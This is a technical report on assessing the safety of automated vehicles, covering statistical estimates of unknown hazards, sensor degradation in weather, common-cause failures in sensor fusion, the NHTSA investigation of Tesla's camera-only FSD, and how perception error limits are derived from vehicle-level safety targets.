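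The time saved by testing pairs of conditions instead of every combination grows quickly with the number of conditions. Simulating the million or so combinations of twenty yes-or-no conditions would take about two years at one minute each, and ten more conditions would multiply that time by 1,024. Eight well-chosen tests cover all 760 pairs of values for the original twenty. However, any four of those conditions have 16 possible settings, so eight tests miss at least half of them, and the white-truck crash happened only because four circumstances coincided. Covering all pairs also doesn't give a crash rate, because some pairs occur daily and others once in a decade.

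Some differences between scenes never appear in such a table. Philip Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, so all three conditions have the value "yes" in both. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, a self-driving car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round.

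Simulation makes tests easier to run, but Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, observes that simulators and closed test tracks cover only things that somebody has thought of. Engineers can reduce this limitation by drawing scenarios at random. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a probability distribution over traffic conditions to estimate how often a safety measure falls below a threshold. The estimate can include failures that nobody has identified, provided that the distribution contains their causes. For example, a distribution that describes only the positions and speeds of other vehicles excludes floods, so the estimate would omit failures caused by flooding.

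Recordings of driving can contain conditions that nobody thought of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) looks for statistically unusual relations within scenes and models them as possible new triggering conditions. Rare conditions may be missing from the recordings, however, especially if the company recording them keeps its cars off the road in storms.

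### Generating edge cases with language models

Language models can also produce unusual tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. One language model wrote the room layouts and another criticised them. After each simulation, the software prompted for variations on the layout if it had caused trouble, or for something new if it had not. The paper compared this method with two random generators, using 512 layouts from each method and running each layout 50 times.

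The robot completed 82% of its runs in random layouts with one to ten obstacles and 79.6% in those with five to ten. It succeeded less often and collided more in the language model's layouts. The lowest-scoring layout had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs there. The written description helps an engineer see what may have gone wrong. The comparison with random layouts is less convincing, since the language model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles. Random layouts with the same numbers would have better shown how much its choice of positions contributed to the difference.

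Hodge and colleagues found that the language model covered less of the space than random generation and tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions. They recommend using both methods together and acknowledge that their method has no absolute measure of coverage. It adds to the list of known hazards but does not estimate how many remain unidentified.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. Dividing each species' count by the total leaves no probability for species they haven't caught. The statistician I. J. Good published a solution in 1953 that also carries Alan Turing's name, and Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to the conditions that machine-learning systems meet in use. If $n$ is the number of events and $f_1$ the number of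 kinds that have occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next event is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose a test fleet has recorded 200 hazardous events in 1,000 hours, and 12 kinds of event have occurred only once. The estimated share of further events that will be of a new kind is 12/200, or about 6%. At 0.2 events an hour, that is 0.012 new kinds an hour, or one about every 83 hours.

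Exactly 12 of the 200 events are the only one of their kind, so an event removed at random has a 12 in 200 chance of being of a kind not found among the other 199. If the next event comes from the same source as the others, it has about the same chance of being of a new kind, which is why the kinds seen once matter.

An estimate from 200 events is imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the number of events. For 200 events, that is a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate itself, although many distributions produce smaller errors.

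Whether one new kind every 83 hours is acceptable depends on how much harm the events cause and how much the cars will drive. A fleet of 500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would initially have about 60 events a day of kinds missing from the list. The estimate can also supply a probability needed in a safety analysis. In an example by Gansch and Adee, an object in front of a camera is a car with a probability of 60%, a pedestrian with 30% and unknown with 10%. They chose the 10% for illustration, but engineers could estimate it from field data.

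### Deciding when to stop

A developer who recalculates the estimate after every test and stops at the first low value will sometimes stop because of a lucky run of tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs an upper bound that holds at every point in testing simultaneously, so the developer can check it as often as necessary.

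The method works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the chance of a test revealing a new kind of failure is below some value $u$. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda(u - x)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet and $x$ is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise. If the true chance stays at $u$ or above, the gambler cannot expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below $u$. With $u = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, this takes about 300 tests in a row without a new kind of failure. The full algorithm combines many bet sizes and starting times, since new failures are common early in testing and would ruin a gambler who started then.

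Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI agents that write software. Their bound was tighter than a Good-Turing bound corrected for repeated checking, and even than an uncorrected one. The method estimates the chance of failures that testing has not revealed, which an assessor cannot get from a longer list of edge cases. It still needs tests that represent actual use, which are harder to arrange for a car in traffic than for software handling past user requests.

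*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) estimates completeness by sorting highway scenarios into categories and treating the categories like coupons that a collector draws at random. Engineers can then calculate how many scenarios they need to be confident that the data contains every category above a certain frequency. For a single category that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, about 3,000 independent scenarios give a 95% chance of at least one example. Many rarer categories may still be missing.

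### When the assumptions fail

The 6% estimate assumes that the events are independent, that the environment is stable, and that engineers have a settled way of deciding what counts as a distinct kind of event.

A single storm can violate the assumption that events are independent. Suppose 100 of the 200 events were cars meeting the same kind of flooded street on one morning, and this kind never occurred on any other day. If the engineers count the storm as one event, they have 101 events and 13 kinds seen once, and the estimate rises from 6% to 13%. Counting one morning's weather as 100 separate pieces of evidence had made the list look more complete. Pal and colleagues' analysis of movement data from wearable sensors has a similar problem. They divided recordings of two people into 1,533 five-second windows, with a new one starting every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows share half their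 readings.

The environment also has to stay the same, but new vehicles appear on the road, and a company may expand from a dry city to a wet one. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference between the test conditions and the conditions of use, but nobody can correct for a change they don't know about. If the car's software is updated, the old events show which conditions were hazardous for the previous version, and the new version may handle some of those conditions well and fail in others.

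Deciding what counts as a kind may be the hardest part. Pal and colleagues first sorted their windows into 14 activities. Distinguishing the tilt of the sensor gave them 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement gave them 78. The estimated share of activity in rarely seen kinds rose with each finer division, although the recordings were the same. In the robotaxi example, engineers who treat every flood as one kind might have only two kinds seen once and report 1%. If they separate floods by depth, light and water colour, they might have 60 kinds seen once and report 30%.

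A manufacturer that wants to finish testing has a reason to define kinds of failure broadly, so it should decide what counts as a new kind before it starts counting. Li and colleagues suggest a sensible rule, which is to count a failure as new if the existing remedies would not have dealt with it. This bases the count on what the engineers have fixed. But their method requires that a failure, once seen, never becomes new again. Retraining a neural network can break this condition if the network loses its ability to handle an old case while learning another.

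### The heavy-tail argument

The 6% in the example might consist of 12 missing kinds that each account for 0.5% of events, or of 6,000 kinds that each account for 0.001%. Koopman imagines two cars to show why the difference matters. Both have an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and their developers test them for a billion miles.

One car is vulnerable to 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Its developer sees each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. The other car is vulnerable to 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Its developer also sees about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and they cover only 1% of the kinds that exist. After the developer fixes every one, the car still encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare events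 like these add up to a large share of the total.

The Good-Turing estimate would distinguish the two cars. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kinds would appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. For the other car, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, so the estimate would be 99%. Koopman's figures are illustrative, and the title of a slide on the heavy tail has a question mark. A manufacturer with enough recorded surprises could check how closely its own cars resemble either example.

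Discoveries can also slow down without coming close to stopping. JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a German consultancy's final report on a project to validate automated driving, applies a method from reliability engineering to the risk from unidentified scenarios. One of the models it lists is Crow-AMSAA, which describes how often failures occur as a product improves. If engineers use it for new kinds of event, the expected number found after $t$ hours is $N(t) = kt^{\beta}$, and the current rate of discovery is $\beta N/t$. Suppose the 200 events in the example belong to 30 kinds and $\beta$ is 0.4. After 1,000 hours, the rate is 0.012 new kinds an hour, the same as the Good-Turing estimate. If the curve continued unchanged, the rate would fall to one new kind in 10,000 hours after about 2.9 million hours of driving.

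One reply to Koopman's argument draws on *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), which notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if it never came up during development. A car that has never encountered a person dressed as a giant banana may still stop for one. Hazardous events may therefore have a much lighter tail than unusual events. This makes Koopman's version with 100,000 kinds of surprise less likely, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic, which counts only unsafe surprises.

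One fix may remove many kinds of surprise. If each of the 1,000 fixes in that version removed 50 kinds, the risk would halve and the car would go two million miles between surprises. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman agrees that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help. General rules such as the following-distance formula do this well. Retraining is less dependable, and Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

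In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that finding enough unknown hazards before release may cost too much. They consider a developer with 100 million miles of recorded driving, which would miss more than a third of the events that each occur, on average, once in 100 million miles. They propose releasing the car when the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, then investigating every incident and near miss. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so engineers can learn from them sooner. However, if nearly all the near misses are different too, each fix will again remove little risk, and people on the road will face the remaining risk in the meantime.

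An assessor can avoid counting the kinds of hazardous event by measuring the combined rate of all hazardous events. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer stop testing when they are sufficiently confident that this rate is below a set limit. They assume that the rate is constant and that testing evenly covers the whole operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Under those assumptions, a manufacturer could stop testing while new kinds of event were still appearing, because the measured rate already includes them.

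## Accounting for sensor noise, blind spots and shared failures

A fleet operator can count a hazardous event only if it was recorded. If a car nearly hits a pedestrian its sensors never detected, the log shows an uneventful drive, and the near miss is missing from both the list of hazards and the measured rate of hazardous events. Sensor errors therefore make the safety evidence less reliable, as well as the driving.

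### Four ways a reading can be wrong

If a stopped car is 40 metres ahead, random noise scatters a sensor's repeated readings around that distance, for example 39.7, 40.4 and 40.1 metres. The errors partly cancel, so software can average the readings or, more often, track the object over time and smooth its estimated path.

A steady bias pushes every reading the same way. If a parking bump turns a radar by one degree, the radar places a car 100 metres ahead about 1.7 metres to one side, which is half a lane. Averaging a thousand readings would still give the wrong position. Engineers have to check the sensor against an object at a known position, and repeat the check in service because heat and vibration shift the mounts.

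Fog, glare or dirt can cause a loss of signal. This is dangerous because a blinded sensor detects nothing, just like a working sensor on an empty road. Processing cannot restore light that never reached the camera, so the car needs another sensor that still works, or it has to detect the loss and change how it drives.

A signal can also be strong and clear but false, like the radar echo from a manhole cover or lens flare in a camera image. To catch these errors, the software needs information other than signal strength, such as the height of the echo's source or what another type of sensor shows at the same spot.

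*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) sorts faults by origin instead: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults, in which several causes interact. It assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental faults to ISO 21448, so the origin affects which standard applies. Choosing a remedy also requires knowing how the fault affects the reading. For example, an ageing laser and fog have different origins, but both weaken the light that returns to a lidar, and recalibration helps with neither.

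### How cameras, lidar and radar degrade

A camera depends on light from elsewhere, so darkness, low sun, fog and drops on the lens all reduce what it can distinguish. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, tested this on a track in Virginia. They recorded 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres. One set was taken in clear daylight, and the others in artificial rain of 64 millimetres an hour by day, at night, and at night under street lamps. They then ran ten published neural networks on the images, five that draw boxes around objects and five that trace their outlines.

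For each network, Jiang and colleagues calculated the farthest distance at which it detected the object reliably. They counted detection as reliable if its score, the network's confidence multiplied by how well its box or outline matched the true one, exceeded a set threshold with a set probability. In the example they plot, rain shortened this distance substantially even in daylight. However, the required probability was only 0.5, so at the edge of the "reliable" range the network has about even odds of an adequate detection. They suggest a lower threshold for emergency braking because a miss is so serious. Lowering the score threshold makes sense, since the car should react even to a rough detection, but lowering the required probability would only relabel an unreliable distance as reliable. The recordings also include no dry night, so the effect of darkness can be measured only in rain.

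Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long the reflections take to return. The light has to cross any fog twice. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, models the received power as

$$P_{\text{rec}} \propto P_{\text{emit}}\, e^{-2\alpha R}$$

where $R$ is the distance to the target and $\alpha$ describes how strongly the fog weakens light. The dataset defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, which makes $\alpha$ about 3 divided by the visibility. In light fog with a visibility of 165 metres, a target 50 metres away returns about 16% of the power that it would return in clear air. In dense fog with a visibility of 50 metres, it returns about 0.25%. The fog also reflects light itself. When that reflection is stronger than the target's, the lidar reports a point in the fog, closer than the target. The same fog can thus hide a real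 car and create a false object in front of it.

These percentages follow from a formula for uniform fog. *LIBRE* (2020) describes physical tests of several lidars in a Japanese weather chamber, with visibility of 10 to 80 metres, rain of 30 to 80 millimetres an hour and a lamp imitating strong sun. Some recordings contained almost no data from the targets, the road or the wall ahead. The lidars also detected "rain pillars", which *LIBRE* treats as a sign that chambers need better simulated rain. A lidar that fails a chamber rain test might therefore do better in real rain.

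Radar sends out radio waves, which pass through fog and rain with little loss. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies that found such weather had negligible effects on radar and moderate to severe effects on lidar and cameras. However, radar waves can bounce off a wall or crash barrier and produce a ghost object, and conventional car radar measures height poorly, so an overhead sign or a metal plate in the road may look like an obstacle. Newer "4D" radars also measure elevation, which should help with both. Water and dirt on a radar's cover also weaken its signal. While recording *RADIATE* (2020), a radar dataset, researchers found that heavy snowfall could build up on the sensors and block them within three minutes.

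Artificial rain can make sensors look better than they are. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites measurements at an outdoor rain facility in Ingolstadt, Germany, where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. The rain can also cover too short a distance. In *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a dataset from the same facility, the heaviest rain covers at most 28 metres. To detect a car 100 metres ahead in a cloudburst, a lidar has to send its pulses through more than three times that length of rain.

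### Combining sensors

Engineers combine sensors, a technique known as fusion, to get more accurate measurements and to ensure the car can still detect its surroundings when one sensor fails. Independence between the sensors' errors matters for both purposes.

Averaging is the simplest way to improve accuracy. If each of $n$ sensors has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and all share a bias $b$, averaging reduces the random error to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves the bias at $b$. Suppose the random error is 0.8 metres and the car's clock stamps every reading 25 milliseconds late. If the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, the late timestamps shift every sensor's reading by half a metre in the same direction. Averaging four sensors reduces the random error to 0.4 metres, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.2, but the half-metre bias remains. Because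 the sixteen sensors agree closely, the result looks more trustworthy than it is.

A car needs a rule for when one sensor detects an obstacle and another detects an empty road, because averaging the two readings makes no sense. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only what both miss, but it also brakes for any false detection by either one. If it brakes only when both do, it avoids most false braking, but a miss by either is enough to cause a collision. For two independent sensors that each miss 1% of objects, the car misses 0.01% under the either-sensor rule and 1.99% under the both-sensors rule. A majority vote among three sensors is a compromise between the two rules.

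The 0.01% is correct only if the sensors' misses are independent. Suppose spray from lorries is present 0.5% of the time and makes each sensor miss half the objects, while each sensor's overall miss rate is still 1%. Spray then accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that 1%. The other 0.75 points fall in the remaining 99.5% of the time, when the miss rate is about 0.754%. The probability that both sensors miss an object is

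$$0.005 \times 0.5^2 + 0.995 \times 0.00754^2 \approx 0.00125 + 0.00006 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%, thirteen times the figure for independent sensors. About 96% of these double misses happen in spray. Engineers who tested each sensor separately would still measure 1% for both and have no hint of the problem. The calculation also assumes that, within the spray, each sensor misses objects at random. If both miss the same half, perhaps because those objects are farther away, the figure is about 0.26%.

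Such a shared cause produces a common-cause failure, in which one event makes supposedly separate channels fail together. Adding a third sensor that misses 1% of objects helps much less if spray affects it too:

| Sensors | All miss, if independent | All miss, with spray |
|---|---|---|
| Two, both sensitive to spray | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| Three, all sensitive to spray | 0.0001% | 0.063% |
| Three, one insensitive to spray | 0.0001% | 0.0013% |

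Adding a third spray-sensitive sensor only halves how often all the sensors miss together. Replacing that third sensor with one that works as well in spray as out of it cuts joint misses a hundredfold, even though its own miss rate is no lower.

Shared causes of failure matter more when the individual channels are very reliable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated* (2020) argues that cameras, radar and lidar fused into a single channel overlap in what they detect but are not independent, and proposes separate channels instead. If each channel fails with a probability of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the paper's approximate probability of a human crash, two independent channels fail together with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-10}$. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from something that disables both, the joint probability is at least $2 \times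 10^{-7}$, 500 times higher. Making each channel ten times more reliable while that 1% stayed the same would reduce the joint probability only tenfold, instead of the hundredfold reduction that independent channels would give.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more optimistic about combining different types of sensor. They argue that some pairs have completely uncorrelated errors. For example, metal objects can confuse radar, while bad weather impairs cameras. These different weaknesses are a good reason to expect few shared failures, but snow on the housings can disable both sensors. They also argue that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes a lidar detect objects that aren't there. However, the attenuation formula shows that a lidar can also miss real objects in dense fog.

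Software can also introduce a shared cause of failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) reports preliminary results suggesting that neural networks for perception may not fail independently, even with different sources of data. Those results don't directly apply to sensors as different as cameras and radar. Still, if the people who labelled the training data overlooked overturned lorries, a camera network and a radar network trained on those labels could both fail to detect one.

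### The investigation of Tesla's camera-only system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver is responsible for watching the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced software that detects when poor visibility has degraded the cameras and warns the driver.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the first stage on March 18, 2026, and a second document with the same title opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave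 no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. By that analysis, it would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system still fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly.

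Nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in fog or glare, so nine crashes don't show how dangerous it is in those conditions. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes the count may be too low as a result. The agency planned to examine six more incidents.

In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for monthly mileage, crash logs, test results and everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek (2026) highlighted the request for that document. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded or whether they meant it seriously. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of its answers, including the one on this document.

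The engineering analysis was still open in early December 2026, with no public finding or recall. Tesla had begun releasing version 15 of FSD. In the release notes, included in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla promises better speed control in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. It gives no separate figures for fog or glare and doesn't mention earlier visibility warnings, so NHTSA can't answer its main question from the notes.

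### Whether more sensors make a car safer

Tesla chief executive Elon Musk has said the company removed radar because vision became so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Musk has also argued that disagreements between sensors create a risk of their own, because the car's software has to select which one to use. He considers cameras and neural networks sufficient in principle because people drive with their eyes.

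The argument about disagreement has some merit, because adding a sensor without a good rule for conflicts could make the car perform worse. If a radar often mistakes metal plates for stopped cars, a car that always acts on it will brake needlessly, but the radar adds no safety if the camera always overrides it. Removing the radar ends the conflict, but the car then relies on the camera everywhere, even in fog, which obscures the camera's view.

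A sensor's value also changes with the conditions. Radar may add mostly noise on a clear afternoon and provide the only usable measurement in a dust cloud, so it should get little weight in the first case and a great deal in the second. To weight it correctly, the car has to detect when its cameras are degraded, which NHTSA suspects Tesla's software fails to do. A car with only cameras has to detect this from the images alone, but a car with radar can also compare the two sensors. If the radar tracks a solid object at 60 metres and the camera shows nothing there, something is wrong with one of them, and the car can slow down before determining which.

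This favours using different types of sensor, at least where a car has to operate in fog, dust and low sun. It doesn't prove that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. Proving that would require replaying them with radar data that the cars didn't record, or comparing crash rates in the same conditions for similar cars with and without radar. Tesla could also improve its cameras. In April 2025 it announced that "direct photon counting" eliminates degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests. Even if the technique works for glare, dense fog will still stop much of the light from a distant car reaching the lens.

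### Aircraft accidents without learned perception

Aircraft makers faced these problems long before anyone relied on neural networks for perception. The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, appeared too high. On October 29, 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down on Lion Air flight 610 although the aircraft was not close to stalling. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

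In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the false reading to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The sensor had a steady bias, reading about 21 degrees too high. A second sensor on the other side of the aircraft read correctly, but MCAS used only one of them. A message that should have alerted the crew to the disagreement did not appear because Boeing had not enabled it correctly. Less than five months later, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

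Comparing the two sensors would have exposed a 21-degree difference immediately. It would not have shown which sensor was right, but that wasn't necessary because MCAS could have stayed inactive. Boeing's revised software disables MCAS when the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. Switching off is safe for a function that the aircraft can do without for the rest of the flight, but a driverless car on a motorway cannot switch off its perception.

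The Airbus A330 operating Air France flight 447 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked. It measured its airspeed with three probes and compared the results. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals probably blocked the probes over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. All three probes were of the same type and were exposed to the same ice. The requirements they were approved under did not adequately represent such conditions at high altitude.

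The aircraft's computers detected the inconsistent speeds, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly by hand at night with unreliable instruments. The false readings lasted about a minute at most, but the pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea about four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

A check for invalid data made things worse during the descent. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, although the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speed rose and the warning started again. The check prevented one kind of false warning, but it relied on the designers' reasonable assumption that an aircraft in flight would not be that slow.

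### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should start with tests that give separate results for each condition. An average miss rate for all weather can hide a sensor that is useless in fog, because fog is rare. NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a good model. The agency asks how far away the system can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It requests each answer for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the severity stated where it varies.

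Labels such as "fog" and "heavy snow" are too coarse for a safety assessor, because two foggy drives may leave the camera with very different amounts of information. *RAF* (2026), which presents a method for fusing camera, lidar and radar data, instead sorts 58 recorded drives by how much the weather blocks the camera image. In 21 the image was clear, in 28 the weather hid part of it, and in nine it hid everything. For artificial rain, the assessor should also see the measured intensity and the length of the rain field, not just the pump setting.

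Evidence of shared causes requires simultaneous recordings from all the sensors and an independent record of what was there. If every sensor misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't appear in the car's log, so engineers can't detect the miss from the log alone. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) describes an indoor hall where researchers recorded data from a camera, a lidar and a radar together in fog and in rain of up to 98 millimetres an hour. They synchronised the sensors with a positioning system that can serve as the reference. With such data, engineers can compare the number of double misses with the number expected if the sensors were independent. In the spray example, 10,000 objects would produce about one double miss if the sensors were independent and about thirteen if they were not. Engineers have to include spray in the test in its real proportion, or test it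 separately and weight the result by how often spray occurs.

Simulation is currently a poor substitute for field data. *FogDrive* and *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* both leave the radar data undegraded to avoid adding artefacts that a real radar would not produce. This is defensible for a research dataset, but a manufacturer that tests fusion on such data has assumed that radar keeps working, so it cannot use the result as evidence that it does. Possenti and colleagues offer a more flexible tool, with 94 routines that add faults to recordings (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) at four levels of severity. Engineers can use it to test what happens when chosen faults coincide, but they still need field data to find out how often those faults coincide on the road. The assessor should also look beyond weather to anything that several sensors share, such as a power supply, a clock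 or a washer system.

The manufacturer then has to show that the car can detect when its sensors are degraded. The sensor data may contain some of the information needed. *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019) reports from climate-chamber tests that the number of lidar points scattered by fog or rain tracks the conditions closely enough to estimate how degraded the sensor is. A learned model's estimate of its own uncertainty may also help. Each sensor needs such a check before its data enters the fusion software because, as Possenti and colleagues point out, fusion can mask degradation without identifying the faulty sensor. Without these checks, a car could drive for weeks with two of its three sensors faulty and nobody aware of it.

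The results should include how often the check recognises real degradation, how often it raises a false alarm, and how long it takes. NHTSA asks Tesla for these counts and for the delay between each step, from an obscured area coming into view to the system recognising it, issuing an alert and handing over control. At 30 m/s, a car travels 30 metres during each second of delay. The form of the alert also matters, and NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed Tesla's alert from red to yellow and removed the chime.

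NHTSA also asks which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. This may be the most useful question in the letter, but a manufacturer can answer it only for conditions it has thought of. An assessor should therefore have someone outside the development team choose some of the test conditions and keep them secret until the software is final.

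## Deriving limits on perception error from the system's safety goal

A test might show that a car detects pedestrians from 60 metres away in fog. Whether that is far enough depends on the car's speed, how hard it can brake and what collision rate is acceptable. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, therefore propose deriving perception requirements from a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle. The requirements should state what information the car needs about its surroundings, from what distance, and how uncertain or late that information may be in each kind of situation. The limits can be looser for slight roughness in the road, which affects only comfort, than for a big pothole, which affects safety.

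### From collisions per hour to misses per encounter

The derivation starts with the acceptance criterion for the whole car. Suppose it allows at most $10^{-7}$ collisions an hour, or one in ten million hours. Suppose too that the car has 0.1 dangerous encounters an hour, meaning situations in which it will hit something unless it reacts. If perception misses the object, other protections may still prevent the collision, such as a separate emergency brake or a pedestrian who jumps clear. If these fail one time in ten, the largest acceptable miss rate $p$ follows from

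$$0.1 \times p \times 0.1 \leq 10^{-7} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \leq 10^{-5}$$

Perception may therefore miss the object in at most one encounter out of 100,000. These figures are illustrative, and a real safety case would need evidence for each. The calculation also assigns the whole allowance to perception misses, although planning mistakes, worn brakes and late detections cause collisions too. If engineers reserve half the allowance for these other causes, the limit falls to $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

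The one-in-ten figure is probably the easiest to get wrong, because it must apply to encounters in which perception has already failed. A backup camera might miss one pedestrian in ten overall, but the pedestrians that the main camera misses are likely to be hard to see, such as those in dark coats on unlit roads. If the backup misses half of those, the limit for the main system falls to $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

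An average can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose the car has 0.09 encounters an hour by day, with a miss rate of $10^{-6}$, and 0.01 an hour at night, with a miss rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. It has about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ collisions an hour and meets the criterion, yet it is 50 times as likely to miss a person in a night encounter. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers working to ISO 21448 divide the whole-system criterion into targets for separate classes of scenario. A separate target for night encounters would reveal the higher miss rate.

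Other kinds of error need limits in other units:

| Error | How it can cause harm | Unit of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The car does not brake for a real object | Misses per dangerous encounter |
| False detection | The car brakes hard for nothing and the driver behind hits it | Needless emergency stops per hour |
| Position error | The car places a cyclist beside its path instead of in it | Metres, at a stated distance |
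| Delay | The car starts to brake too late | Seconds after the object becomes visible |

Engineers count missed objects per encounter, because a car can miss an object only when one is there, and false detections per hour, because they can happen at any moment. The limit on position error depends on the geometry. If a cyclist's handlebar reaches half a metre into the car's path, a sideways error of just over half a metre makes the cyclist appear to be outside it. At 50 metres, that is an angle of about 0.6 degrees.

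Perception can also be wrong about the road itself. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel where conditions such as lane markings are good enough. If perception wrongly reports good conditions, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. In their functional-safety analysis, they gave this function no special integrity requirement because the driver remains responsible for the car. But in their SOTIF analysis of the same event, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries. A team that set error limits only for components with a high functional-safety rating would have missed this hazard.

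### Why a score for single frames does not settle the matter

Developers often measure a detector by the share of camera frames in which it misses an object. For the same share, the chance of missing the object in every frame can be well below or well above the limit of $10^{-5}$, depending on whether the misses are independent. Suppose the share is 10% and the car gets ten frames of a pedestrian while it still has time to stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is $0.1^{10}$, or $10^{-10}$, which is 100,000 times lower than the limit. If the detector misses the pedestrian either in all ten frames or in none, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times higher than the limit.

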